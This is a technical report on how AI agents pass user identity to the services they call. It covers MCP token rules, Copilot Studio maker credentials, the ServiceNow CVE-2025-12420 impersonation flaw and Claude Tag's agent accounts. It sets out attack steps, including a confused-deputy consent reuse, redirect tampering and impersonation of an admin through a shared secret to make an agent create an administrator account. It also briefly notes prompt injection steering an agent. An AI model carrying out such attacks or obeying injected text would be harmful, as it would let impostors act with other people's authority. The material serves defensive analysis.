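The Model Context Protocol dropped that assumption in June. MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins, because a separate authorization server would do both, as Parecki (2025), an editor of OAuth 2.1, explained. This made MCP servers easier to build, but one authorization server could now issue tokens for dozens of them, so each token had to specify where it was valid. The Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore required clients to name the intended server when requesting a token, so that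 a malicious server couldn't collect tokens that work elsewhere. The June version of the protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) explicitly banned passthrough.

Later revisions kept both rules and changed other parts of the login. The November 2025 revision lets servers request more permissions when a tool needs them, so clients don't have to request them all at the start (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 release ties a client's registration to the authorization server that issued it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also requires clients to check that a login code came from the right authorization server, if the reply identifies one.

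The July release also abolished sessions. Each request is now self-contained and includes a field with the client's name, such as `my-app`. The client fills in this field itself, so the name proves no more than the text `requested_by: alice` sent with a shared key. The Model Context Protocol includes a warning against a similar mistake with stored data. A server should link a shopping cart, for example, to a user ID from a verified token, never to one the client supplied.

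Authorization as a whole is still optional in the Model Context Protocol. A draft of the specification from the end of October 2026 kept that wording, along with the ban on servers accepting or forwarding tokens meant for anyone else. A server that adopts OAuth and forwards Alice's token therefore breaks the authorization rules, even though it gives the payments API more information than a server with no login, which breaks none of them.

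### How common is passthrough?

There doesn't seem to be a published figure for what share of tool servers forward the user's token. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers for nine types of flaw, but none of the nine covers audience checks or forwarding. Huang and colleagues counted servers that don't tell their callers apart, which is a different fault.

The nearest evidence comes from bug reports. In September 2025, three months after the ban, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues collected discussions from 473 actively maintained MCP server projects on GitHub for *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026). They read 833 discussions of confirmed faults and sorted the faults into 73 specific types. The token-validation faults include servers forwarding tokens upstream without proper verification, so passthrough occurs in real projects.

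The number of bug reports about token passthrough would be a poor guide to how often it happens, because people report bugs when something fails, and passthrough usually makes the call succeed. A developer who tests the refund tool receives a refund, and the payments API's log contains a plausible name. Many of these servers may forward tokens without anyone noticing a fault.

Scanning from outside wouldn't easily measure token forwarding either. A researcher could present an MCP server with a token meant for another service and see whether the server accepts it. That would test the audience check but wouldn't reveal what the server sends onward. To observe the forwarding, the researcher would need the server's code or access to the API behind it.

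In September 2026 WorkOS, a vendor, described audience validation as "still widely omitted". Its judgment doesn't show how common token forwarding is, because some servers that omit the check may use a service account for the next call instead of forwarding the user's token.

### The second hop in 119 OAuth servers

Many MCP servers obtain a separate credential for the service they call. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues could test, 81 (68%) are also OAuth clients of another service. In their example, the user's client logs in to an MCP server for Notion, a note-taking application, and the server separately obtains a Notion token to access the user's account. The server's calls to Notion can therefore still identify the user, through a token that Notion issued for its own API.

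This arrangement has two logins, and protecting one doesn't automatically protect the other. Zhou and colleagues confirmed flaws in the second login on 18 of the 119 servers, or 22% of the 81 that have one.

Twelve servers required their own clients to use PKCE, a safeguard that uses a one-time secret to make an intercepted login code useless, but omitted it when they logged in to the next service. Nothing tied the code from that second login to the request that had produced it. The omission may be less serious there than on the first login, because a server can often keep a permanent secret that a thief would also need, while a program on a user's laptop usually can't.

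The other flaw arises after Alice logs in at the outside service, when her browser returns to the MCP server and the server must send her on to the client where she started. Of the 81 servers, 40 put the return address in a value that travels through the browser. Seven of those 40 failed to protect it, so an attacker could change the address and receive the code meant for Alice's client. Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers store the address themselves and send only a random reference through the browser.

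An attacker who succeeds gets access as Alice. The service at the end of the chain receives a valid token with the correct audience and Alice's name, for a request she never made. No check at that service can detect this, because the chain broke during the login.

The Model Context Protocol describes another attack of this kind, also called a confused deputy. Suppose an MCP server gives many clients access to an outside accounting service, which recognizes the server by one fixed client ID.

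1. Alice logs in normally. The accounting service stores a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved this client ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and sends Alice a link that starts a login for it.
3. If she opens the link, the accounting service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, since the request has the same client ID as before.
4. The MCP server sends the resulting code to the attacker's address, and the attacker trades it for a token.

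Alice approved the MCP server's access for her own client, and the attacker has reused that approval for a different client. Separate tokens don't prevent this. The MCP server must itself get Alice's consent for each client before it sends her to the accounting service. The consent screen must show the client's name, the permissions it requests, and the address that will receive the result.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Only 19 were second-hop flaws (one server had both kinds of second-hop flaw), but only two of the nine tests examined the second hop. The sample contained only servers that let clients register automatically, so the percentages may not apply to servers that companies set up by hand.

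### A separate token for each service

To keep Alice's name without passthrough, the refund server needs a new token that identifies her and is meant for the payments API. If the API belongs to another company, Alice can log in there once, as Notion users do. If it uses the shop's own login system, the refund server can use token exchange instead. With its own identity at the authorization server, it could receive this:

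```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-server",
    "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "payments-api",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796479500
}
```

The payments API can now log the refund server that called it, the billing agent that called the refund server, and Alice. The token permits refunds but not payouts, and the billing agent never holds a credential for the payments API.

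Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026) describe a large-scale version of this design in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*. Within a year, teams at large organizations had built dozens of internal MCP servers. Some had no authentication, some used one API key for all callers, and a few used OAuth. The reported remedy is a gateway, now in production, in front of all the servers. It authenticates each caller against the company's login system and finds the right credential for the next service. The MCP servers only have to verify the gateway's tokens, using a shared library.

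Authorization is optional in MCP, and a company can follow the specification and still have a different login on every server. Kumar and colleagues blame MCP for this disorder, saying it leaves authentication "entirely to the implementer". That is an overstatement, because since June 2025 the specification has required OAuth servers to check each token's audience.

When an agent acts for a user, the gateway relies on token exchange. With Alice and the billing agent, it would work like this:

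1. Alice logs in through the billing agent. The company's login system issues a token whose audience is the billing agent's own client ID.
2. The billing agent sends this token to the login system and asks for one that is valid at the gateway.
3. The login system checks the old token and issues a new one, with Alice in `sub`, the billing agent in `act`, and the gateway as the audience.
4. The gateway checks the new token before it passes the call on.

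According to Kumar and colleagues, the most common misconfiguration is in the third step. The login system should check that the old token's audience is the billing agent, but it is easy to enter the gateway as the expected audience instead, because the request is going there. The login system will then reject every correct request, since no token from the first step has the gateway as its audience.

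A failure like that is at least noticeable. Turning off the audience check to get the exchange working may do more damage, because another program could then trade in a token that Alice obtained for a different purpose. The same rule applies when the refund server exchanges a token: the token it presents should be meant for the refund server itself, and only the new one should be meant for the payments API.

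Clients can also present a token they already have, which the gateway validates with the login system. This is simpler, but Kumar and colleagues note that only the full exchange preserves the identities of both the user and the agent. To follow MCP's rules, the gateway would also have to confirm that the token was meant for it.

Some services accept only a static key or a service account, so token exchange cannot pass Alice's name to them. For these services, the gateway identifies the user, checks whether that person may use the service account, and then attaches the credential, recording both identities. In the shop, the gateway would allow Alice's refund and block Dave's, which removes the confused deputy. The payments API would still receive only the account's name, so tracing a refund to Alice would require finding the matching entry in the gateway's log.

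The gateway's builders wrote the paper, which gives no figures on errors or incidents. They found the standards mature, but the organizational work was hard because every server team had to agree to use the gateway and the identity team had to turn on token exchange, which it had never needed before.

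## Microsoft Copilot Studio agents that run on their builder's credentials

Microsoft Copilot Studio lets people build agents with little or no programming. Microsoft calls these builders *makers*. A maker adds tools to an agent, many of them through *connectors*, ready-made links to services such as SharePoint or a database. If a tool needs a login, the maker chooses whose login it uses.

With *end-user credentials*, the agent asks the person in the conversation to sign in to the service, then acts with that person's permissions. With *maker credentials*, the agent uses its builder's stored login, no matter who is talking to it. The service receives a person's name either way, but with maker credentials it receives the builder's name, and the builder is usually not the person making the request.

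### Dave asks about order 4471

Bob, the shop's engineer, builds an agent called `order-helper` to answer colleagues' questions about orders. He gives it a tool that looks up records in the customer database, tests the tool with his own login, and leaves the tool set to use maker credentials. Then he shares the agent with the whole company.

Dave works in the warehouse and has no access to the customer database. A kettle came back without a return slip, so he asks the agent for the name and phone number of the customer who placed order 4471.

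1. Dave is signed in to Microsoft Teams, so Copilot Studio knows who is asking.
2. The agent picks the lookup tool and fills in the order number.
3. The connector sends the query to the database with Bob's login.
4. The database finds that Bob may read customer records and returns the name and phone number.
5. The agent gives Dave the answer.

In simplified form, the two systems might log this:

```text
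Copilot Studio   10:15:40  user=dave  agent=order-helper  tool=customer-lookup
Database         10:15:41  read customers  order=4471  user=bob
```

| | Who asked | Which agent acted | Whose permissions applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Bob (wrong) | Unknown | Bob's |
| Copilot Studio | Dave | `order-helper` | Bob's, through the stored login |
| Dave | Himself | `order-helper` | Not shown in the answer |

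Obsidian Security's *Maker Mode Security* (2026) describes the same split between logs when an agent uses Salesforce, a sales database. Salesforce records a valid session by the administrator who built the agent, Copilot records that a user called the agent, and neither log connects the two events. Salesforce has no access to Copilot's log when it allows or denies a request.

With end-user credentials, Dave would get a sign-in prompt, and the database would refuse him. Microsoft describes this refusal as intended behavior. End-user credentials also produce a better audit record when the user does have access. Microsoft says that for most Copilot Studio connectors to Microsoft 365 services, audit logs show the user along with information about the agent, which is close to delegation.

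"Maker credentials" can also include an API key that the maker has stored, since Microsoft's control for blocking maker credentials blocks stored keys too. If Bob had connected the database with a project key, the database would have received no person's name, as with the shop's shared key.

### What Bob's login lets other people do

Microsoft's security researchers warned about this setup in a February 2026 blog post on ten common mistakes in building agents. They wrote that with maker authentication, every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions. Those permissions are the most a user can get, and the agent's tools may allow less. If Bob's tool can only look up one order at a time, Dave can't use it to delete the customer table, even though Bob could. But a tool that runs any query the agent writes would give Dave access to nearly everything Bob can reach, and the database would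 have no basis for rejecting the queries.

Microsoft also warns that maker authentication weakens separation of duties, the rule that certain tasks need two different people. Suppose the shop requires Carol in finance to approve refunds above $200. Carol builds an agent to help her team with approvals and leaves its tool set to use her login. Alice can now request a $310 refund and ask Carol's agent to approve it. The payments system records a request from Alice and an approval from Carol, so the refund appears to follow the rule, even though Carol never saw it.

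The wrong name also makes incidents harder to investigate. If somebody uses `order-helper` to collect customers' phone numbers, the database log shows Bob as the user. An investigator can tell that something is missing from a log entry with no name, but an entry with `user=bob` looks complete. Bob may also struggle to show which queries he made himself, because they are logged under the same name.

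### When the builder changes jobs

When an agent runs on maker credentials, its access can change when its builder's role does. If Bob is promoted and gains access to payroll records, a tool with broad database access may gain it too, even though nobody has changed the agent. If he moves to a team that doesn't need customer data, the shop should remove his access, but `order-helper` will then stop working for everyone.

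The effect of Bob's departure is harder to predict, because it probably depends on the connected service. A service that checks every login with the company's central directory can refuse Bob's credentials as soon as the shop disables his account. A service that has its own user accounts or accepts a long-lived key may keep accepting them for months. In one of Obsidian Security's scenarios, an IT administrator leaves, the company disables the account, and the agent keeps querying the personnel system with the stored credentials. Obsidian Security, which sells a product that detects this, presents the outcome as a general rule. Microsoft says more cautiously that agents whose owners have left "might continue to run, interact with users, or access data".

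Administrators can give an abandoned agent a new owner. Microsoft's *MC1162291* (2025), a notice to customers, announced this option for shared agents in autumn 2025 and said that the previous owner loses access. The new owner should still check the login behind each tool, because the agent's owner may not be the person whose credentials the tool uses.

### Which login is the default?

Obsidian Security says Copilot Studio uses maker credentials by default. Microsoft says in its February post that tools use end-user credentials by default, and that makers who switch to their own credentials get an automatic warning. But a few lines earlier in the same post, Microsoft says makers may use their own login because "it is the default setting of certain tools".

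Two builders' reports fit Microsoft's general statement. The blog It Ain't Boring (2025) describes a first attempt to add an MCP server to a Copilot Studio agent. The agent kept asking for a login, and the blogger traced this to the "Credentials to use" setting, which was set to end-user credentials. Duffy (2026), writing on a Microsoft support forum, wanted his agent's users to get data from ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, through his own read-only access. He had to find the same setting and switch it to maker credentials.

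A new tool normally starts with end-user credentials, but Microsoft's post doesn't list the exceptions. Triggers, which start an agent when something happens in another system, have been a much larger exception. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* states that only the maker's account can authenticate a trigger.

A safer default may stop makers who would share their access without thinking about it, but it won't stop those who have decided to share it. Someone like Duffy changes the setting on purpose, because he wants colleagues to see data that they can't reach themselves.

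### Finding these agents and blocking them

Along with its warnings, Microsoft published search queries for Defender, its security product. They find MCP tools with maker credentials, unused connections that still contain a maker's login, agents whose owners' accounts are disabled, and published agents that use maker authentication. Maester, an open-source testing tool, has a similar check, *AI agents should not use author (maker) authentication for connections*. These searches find risky settings, but someone still has to check whether anyone has misused them.

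Microsoft's example is a help desk agent. A member of the support team connects it to a company database through an MCP tool, then turns off authentication for the agent itself because only employees will use it. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten problems. Turning off authentication is the worst of them for the delegation chain. In Dave's case the platform still had his name, but without a login to the agent, neither the platform nor the database can identify the user.

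Microsoft says agents that run on their builder's login, which it calls maker credentials, are surprisingly common, but it gives no count. Obsidian Security reports that 90% of agents in enterprise software have excessive permissions and blames maker credentials, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. Neither source shows what share of Copilot Studio agents run on maker credentials.

Administrators can also forbid maker credentials, though this control took a long time to arrive. In its first notice, reproduced by the IT company itelio, Microsoft planned a preview for early August 2025 and general availability that fall. M365 Admin's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* reproduces a notice with a release date of September 19, 2025, and another copy from itelio gives October 30. According to Microsoft's release plan, the preview opened on September 3, 2025, and general availability moved to August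 2026. The last notice, also reproduced by itelio, set the date at August 25, 2026, but it came out before the release and doesn't prove that Microsoft kept to that date.

According to Microsoft's documentation, both kinds of credentials are enabled by default. To block maker credentials, an administrator has to turn them off for each *environment*, a container for agents that share the same policies, or for a group of environments.

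Turning off builder credentials switches every tool on every agent in the environment to end-user credentials almost immediately, and people who start new conversations get sign-in prompts. In the shop, Dave would lose his access to customer records through `order-helper`, while colleagues with their own database access could keep using the agent.

Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM566873* (2026) describes a narrower measure, a check that stops makers from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials. Bob could still build and test `order-helper` with his own login, but he couldn't share it with the company while it relied on that login. A notice reproduced by itelio gave July 24, 2026, as the preview date, and the roadmap listed general availability as planned for September.

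### Agents with nobody there to sign in

Some uses of maker credentials are reasonable. Microsoft recommends them for low-risk tools, such as one that gets a weather forecast or finds a support team's phone number by postal code. Asking each user to sign in for these tools would protect nothing. Microsoft also lists channels where tools can't ask users to sign in, including mobile apps and the demonstration website. On those channels, a tool that needs a login has to use the maker's credentials.

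Maker credentials are easiest to justify when an agent runs in the background, because no user is present to answer a sign-in prompt. Suppose Bob builds a second agent, `returns-agent`, which starts whenever a customer's email reaches the returns inbox and updates the order in the database. Microsoft's documentation warns that such an agent will fail if an administrator blocks maker credentials in its environment. A company that wants to block them for its chat agents may therefore need to keep its background agents in a separate environment.

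reshmee.netlify.app's *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide, advises makers to use their credentials for background agents but to treat them like service accounts, with as few permissions as possible. In its example, an agent answers emails about holiday plans. The maker lets the email tool send and reply but turns off its ability to list or open messages, so that a malicious email can't persuade the agent to reveal the rest of the inbox.

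That is good advice for limiting what the agent can do, but the log will still show Bob's name. Microsoft tells makers in its training material that an event-triggered agent performs all its actions "as you". A personal account is therefore a poor service account, even when its permissions are narrow.

### Triggers that run as the user

Microsoft has since announced triggers that use end-user credentials. According to a notice reproduced by itelio, a preview was due on July 30, 2026. Ferreira's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* reproduces an earlier announcement that explains the steps. The maker publishes the agent and shares it with a user, who configures and enables it. The agent then runs in the background for that user.

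If Alice enabled `returns-agent` this way, its calls would use her login, and any refund it issued would be subject to her $200 limit. This restores the link to the person who authorized the agent, since it acts on the standing permission Alice gave when she turned it on. Her login doesn't identify who triggered the run, in this case a customer who sent an email. But the customer has no authority over the shop's database, so the database should apply Alice's permissions.

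If the credential doesn't also name the agent, this is still impersonation.

### What Entra Agent ID changes

Microsoft has also begun giving agents their own identities in Entra, the directory where organizations manage accounts and logins. An *Entra Agent ID* is a kind of service account reserved for an agent. In spring 2026 it was still an optional preview in Copilot Studio, described in Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)*. By November, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, every new agent received one and administrators could no longer opt out. Some Microsoft pages date this change to May and others to July.

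An Agent ID makes the agent visible to administrators, but Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* states that enabling Agent IDs doesn't change how an agent authenticates. If `order-helper` has an Agent ID but its lookup tool uses maker credentials, the database still receives Bob's name.

The new identity does give administrators a list of the connectors an agent uses, and they can set conditions on that access, such as network location. Those conditions currently apply only when the agent runs in Teams. The list also leaves out custom connectors and MCP servers, so it wouldn't include the database tool in Microsoft's help desk example.

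Copilot Studio records the agent's owner as a *sponsor* of the new identity. For `order-helper`, that is Bob. Naming him is correct here because the sponsor is the person responsible for the agent, not the person who made a request.

An agent can also log in as itself. Microsoft explains that in Entra, an agent that responds to a user can obtain a token for that user, while an autonomous agent obtains a token whose subject is the agent. In October 2026, Moore announced agent accounts for Copilot Studio in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*. The accounts are meant for agents that belong to the organization and keep running when people change jobs. According to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, such an agent can have its own Microsoft 365 account, with a place in the company directory and access to Teams and Outlook.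 KBY Technologies lists the feature as a preview.

With its own account, `returns-agent` would no longer depend on Bob. His promotion wouldn't expand its access, his departure wouldn't stop it, and the database would record the agent's name instead of his. For an unattended run, the options compare like this:

| Login used by `returns-agent` | Person the database identifies | Agent the database identifies |
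|---|---|---|
| Maker credentials | Bob, whatever started the run | None |
| End-user credentials, after Alice enables the agent | Alice | None, unless the connector adds it |
| The agent's own account | None | `returns-agent` |

An agent account therefore replaces a wrong name with the correct one, but doesn't link the run to the person who triggered it. The missing link matters little for a nightly job that nobody requested, but it matters more if Alice starts the job by messaging the agent. As with any service account, the database can't apply Alice's permissions unless the agent uses a token for her instead of its own account.

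## The ServiceNow flaw that accepted an email address as proof of identity

In 2025, a flaw in ServiceNow, a cloud platform that companies use for IT support and other internal work, let a caller act as any user with only that user's email address and a secret that was the same for every customer. The user never had to log in. When a Copilot Studio agent runs on Bob's stored login, the database gets the wrong name, but Bob did log in at some point.

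Aaron Costello, who leads security research at AppOmni, reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. On October 30, ServiceNow fixed it on most of the systems it hosts. The company made the flaw public on January 12, 2026, as CVE-2025-12420, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Costello explains how it worked in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*. AppOmni sells security software for ServiceNow, so its technical findings deserve more trust than its descriptions of how serious the flaw was.

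### How a chat application vouches for a user

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, handles routine requests such as password resets and equipment orders. Many employees would rather ask for these in Slack or Microsoft Teams than log in to ServiceNow, so the chatbot also accepts messages from outside platforms.

Suppose the shop uses ServiceNow for IT support and has connected it to a chat application. Alice asks there for a new headset:

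1. The chat application has already checked Alice's login.
2. It passes her message to ServiceNow and proves its own identity with a secret that belongs to the connection.
3. It also tells ServiceNow that the message comes from Alice's email address.
4. ServiceNow looks for a user account with the same address and finds Alice's.
5. The chatbot orders the headset as Alice, with her permissions.

ServiceNow calls the fourth step *auto-linking*. In a guide last edited in October 2024, ServiceNow (2020) explains that it authenticates the outside platform and then matches the user by email address alone. The design therefore predates the AI agent connections that Costello examined.

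ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2025) describes a user with matching email addresses as "automatically linked (authenticated)". In earlier releases, the chatbot asked people to link their accounts or continue as guests, a step that auto-linking removed.

"Authenticated" overstates this check, because an email address shows which account to use but not that the account's owner is present. Alice's colleagues and customers all know hers. The proof comes from the first two steps, in which the chat application checks Alice's login and ServiceNow checks that the message came from the chat application. This is reasonable as long as nobody else can pose as the chat application.

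### One secret for every customer

ServiceNow later added AI agents and new connections that let outside agents reach them. These connections reused the chatbot's way of identifying callers, and AppOmni found two problems with how ServiceNow had set them up.

The first problem was that every customer's system had the same secret, and it never changed. Someone who learned it at one company could use it at any other company where the new connections were active. By itself, the secret gave a caller little power, because ServiceNow still treated the caller as an unknown outsider.

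The second problem was that the connections required only an email address to link a caller to an account. If the shop's chat application had been the only program with the secret, ServiceNow would have been trusting only that application to name the right user. Because the secret was the same everywhere, ServiceNow was trusting anyone who had it. This route bypassed the password check, the company's single sign-on and the second login factor.

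ServiceNow's product already had better options. ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication* describes how a sender can sign each message with a token created in the customer's own system. For conversations by text message, ServiceNow also documents a setting that requires a verification question and a second factor before linking an account. With a separate secret for each customer, only people who had obtained that customer's secret could have exploited the flaw. According to AppOmni, requiring a second factor would have stopped the impersonation even then.

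### A name chosen by the caller

Suppose an attacker had used the flaw against the shop and given Carol's email address. A simplified log entry might read:

```text
ServiceNow     14:02:11  update  record=employee-118       user=carol
```

Unlike an entry for a shared key, this one names a person, Carol, who didn't make the change. An investigator would probably start by asking her why she changed the record.

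Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether the person who started a conversation was impersonating another user. He suggested looking for other signs, such as a network address that an administrator doesn't normally use or a new account with an outside email address. Those signs can expose a careless attacker, but they are only circumstantial evidence.

The flaw also let callers choose their permissions by choosing which user to impersonate, whereas a shared key gives every caller the same permissions. An attacker would naturally choose an administrator. Even correct access rules would not help, because ServiceNow applied them to the impersonated user instead of the actual caller.

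| What the receiving system relies on | Name it records | Who determines the name | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | None | Nobody | The key's |
| Maker credentials | Bob | The person who set up the tool | Bob's |
| Secret known outside the company, plus an email address | Any user | The caller | That user's |
| Signed token for Alice | Alice | The company's login system | Alice's |

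Like the email address, the text field `requested_by: alice`, sent alongside a shared key, is unproven. If the payments API only logs that field, the worst result is a false log entry, whereas ServiceNow used the email address as a login.

### What the agents added

AppOmni rates the risk from the two identity problems alone as "relatively minimal". The older chatbot could only follow workflows that a developer had written in advance. Costello found that an attacker could send a message to a company's human support staff under a colleague's name, which might trick someone into helping. But any reply went to an address the attacker didn't control.

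The new connections also let callers start AI agents. Costello found that an agent could run outside testing as long as it was switched on and the supposed user had the necessary permissions. Most people who knew the platform believed that the company first had to make the agent available in a chat channel.

One of the example agents ServiceNow shipped with its agent software could create records in any table, including those that hold user accounts and their roles. In Costello's demonstration, this agent created a new administrator account.

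The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it accepted the answer from the same conversation, so someone posing as an administrator could also approve the change. A confirmation step like this can protect a user from the agent's mistakes, but it can't stop an impersonator whom the platform has already accepted as that user.

According to Willing (2026) in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, Costello's attack needed no clever prompt injection, the technique of hiding instructions in text that a model reads. The agent did what an administrator was allowed to ask for. ServiceNow had used a login method that was tolerable for ordering headsets to protect software that could change almost anything. Costello told TechInformed that the danger grows with each powerful agent a company builds, because an impostor can use it too.

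### What ServiceNow changed

AppOmni reports that ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the powerful example agent. Those changes stopped the attack Costello had demonstrated, but AppOmni warns that customers may have built their own connections with the same weakness. It recommends requiring a second factor for account linking, reviewing each new agent before release, and switching off unused agents. To require the second factor, customers must change the setting and also make sure the script that links the accounts carries out the check.

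Customers whose systems ServiceNow hosts in its cloud didn't have to do anything, according to AppOmni, while those who run the software themselves had to upgrade:

| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

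These figures come from AppOmni. The official vulnerability record, reproduced in GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), lists the same fixed versions but starts the affected range for Now Assist AI Agents at 5.0.26.

ServiceNow emailed its customers about the flaw in October but kept its advisory on a portal only they could read, The Stack reports. The public record appeared in January, two days before Costello planned to publish. ServiceNow told him it had waited to give customers who run their own systems time to upgrade.

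### Did anyone exploit it?

There is no known case of anyone exploiting the flaw. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of exploitation before the October fix. In January, the company said it was still unaware of any attacks on customers. On January 14, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added an entry to the vulnerability record that lists exploitation as "none".

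This is somewhat reassuring, but the flaw made misuse hard to see. If an impersonator's conversations look the same in the logs as the real Carol's, a company could have been attacked and found nothing odd there. ServiceNow could have searched its hosted systems for suspicious use of the shared secret, but its public statement doesn't describe what it checked.

### AppOmni's claims about severity

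ServiceNow's own description confirms the core finding, that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The company credited Costello with the discovery. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* shows that the 9.3 score came from ServiceNow, which had no reason to exaggerate. NIST's own score was 9.8, on an older version of the scale.

AppOmni calls the flaw "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". The company doesn't compare it with others, and its article ends by promoting its own product for protecting ServiceNow agents. "AI-driven" is also debatable, because the cause was a weak login and the agent only made the consequences worse.

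Costello's article says the example agent came with the Now Assist AI application, so customers who had never installed that application shouldn't have had the agent. This conflicts with what he told TechInformed, that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because they all receive the agent by default. AppOmni says nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected products, but that figure covers only AppOmni's customers and doesn't show how many companies had vulnerable settings.

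### What should come with a user's name

A platform that identifies the user to an agent is handling part of authentication. The connection's secret can prove which program sent the message, and it should at least be unique to each customer. The user's identity needs separate proof, so that someone who steals the secret can't also impersonate any user they choose.

The best evidence would be a short-lived token that the company's login system issued for Alice, with the receiving service as its audience. Neither the chat application nor an attacker who had only the connection's secret could forge such a token. Ping Identity, which sells login software, documents token exchange for an agent acting on a user's behalf. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, says that users should delegate authority to an agent, and that the systems the agent calls should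 use the user's context in their authorization decisions and record it in their audit trails.

A chat application may have no such token to send. ServiceNow could then ask Alice to log in once, and record which chat account is hers. That would prove she controls both accounts, but ServiceNow would still have to rely on the chat application to identify who is typing in later conversations. This is probably good enough for ordering a headset, but creating an administrator account should require a fresh login.

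ServiceNow offers stronger ways to identify the caller in its newer agent-to-agent interface. A setup guide by warren_chan, a ServiceNow employee, covers OAuth and API keys, with each key assigned to a user or service account. Shinde, another employee, published an example in April 2026 that uses a single service account with no user login. An outside agent set up this way can't claim to be Carol just by sending her email address. As with any service account, ServiceNow has no record of who asked the agent for help, but this is safer than accepting a false identity.

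A platform can also assign the wrong user when there is no outside caller. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers flag AI identity flaw in ServiceNow & Salesforce*, reports research by the security company Reco on agents that start work when a record triggers them. The platform may decide whom the agent is acting for from a field in the record, the record's owner or the account that created it automatically. Suppose Dave in the warehouse submits a return, and the shop's system makes Carol the owner of every new return. If the agent takes its user from the owner field, it would handle Dave's request with Carol's permissions, even though nobody stole a credential or lied about who they were. To avoid this, the platform would have to save the identity of the logged-in person who submitted the return and give it to the agent, whoever owns the record later.

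## Claude Tag and the choice to give a shared agent its own accounts

Claude Tag is an AI agent that works in Slack, the workplace chat app. Anthropic launched it on June 23, 2026, and it is still in public beta. Anyone in a channel can mention @Claude and give it a task, such as tracking down a bug or answering a question using the company's data. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one Claude per channel that works with everyone there and can schedule tasks for itself.

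In a channel, Claude normally acts under its own accounts, so the services it calls don't receive the name of the person who asked. Anthropic left the name out on purpose, for reasons it gives in *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), whereas in the earlier cases the name was usually lost through a shortcut or a careless setting.

### A refund from a Slack channel

Suppose the shop adds Claude to a private channel, `#returns`, whose members are Alice, Carol and Dave. An administrator creates an account named `claude-returns` at the payments API and lets it refund up to $500, because Carol sometimes needs large refunds. Alice then asks Claude in the channel to refund the $86 for order 4471. Based on the request path that Anthropic documents, this happens next:

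1. Claude starts a session in the thread under Alice's message. The session runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains none of the shop's stored credentials.
2. Claude writes a refund request and sends it toward the payments API.
3. The request reaches Agent Proxy, the boundary between the sandbox and outside systems. The proxy checks whether the administrator's rules allow that destination from this channel.
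4. The proxy takes the key for `claude-returns` from a separate store, attaches it and forwards the request.
5. The payments API issues the refund, and Claude reports the result in the thread.

The two systems would then have records like these:

```text
Slack          14:02:03  alice asks Claude to refund order 4471
Payments API   14:02:11  refund  order=4471  amount=86.00  account=claude-returns
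```

The session includes Alice's name, but the request to the payments API doesn't. The proxy picks a credential by destination and channel, so it would attach the same key if Dave had asked. That key identifies Claude as the caller, which a key shared with a nightly script wouldn't do, but the API still can't apply Alice's $200 limit.

The key stays outside the sandbox and the model never receives it, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing it. The page could still trick the model into sending harmful requests to any service the channel is allowed to use, and the proxy would attach the key to those requests.

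Requests to GitHub pass through a separate proxy, and code changes appear under the Claude GitHub App. In Slack, Claude posts as the Claude app. For every other connected service, Claude uses an account that an administrator set up.

### Direct messages run as the user

If Alice sends Claude a one-to-one direct message instead, the session runs on her own Claude account and uses her *connectors*, the links she has set up to services such as her calendar or Google Drive. If she had connected the payments API, the API would receive her name and apply her limit.

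Direct messages are the one exception. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, a pull request (a proposed code change) that Claude opened from a direct message listed the user as its author. Anthropic now lists the Claude GitHub App as the author there too, but Claude can still reach only the repositories connected to that user's account, so the user's permissions still apply.

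Group direct messages work like channels. Claude uses its own accounts there, since several people are again present.

### Why Anthropic gave Claude its own accounts

Anthropic gives two reasons why acting as the user stops working for a shared agent. One is that agents increasingly work without supervision. Anthropic says agents can reliably complete tasks twice as long as they could about four months earlier, and agents now schedule their own work and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. Suppose Alice asks Claude to check the returns inbox every morning for a month. If Claude used her login, the job would fail when her token expired or when she changed teams.

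The other reason is that several people may direct one agent at once. Anthropic's example is a channel where three engineers and a product manager are debugging together. Claude could use one person's permissions, but no single person's permissions would always be the right ones.

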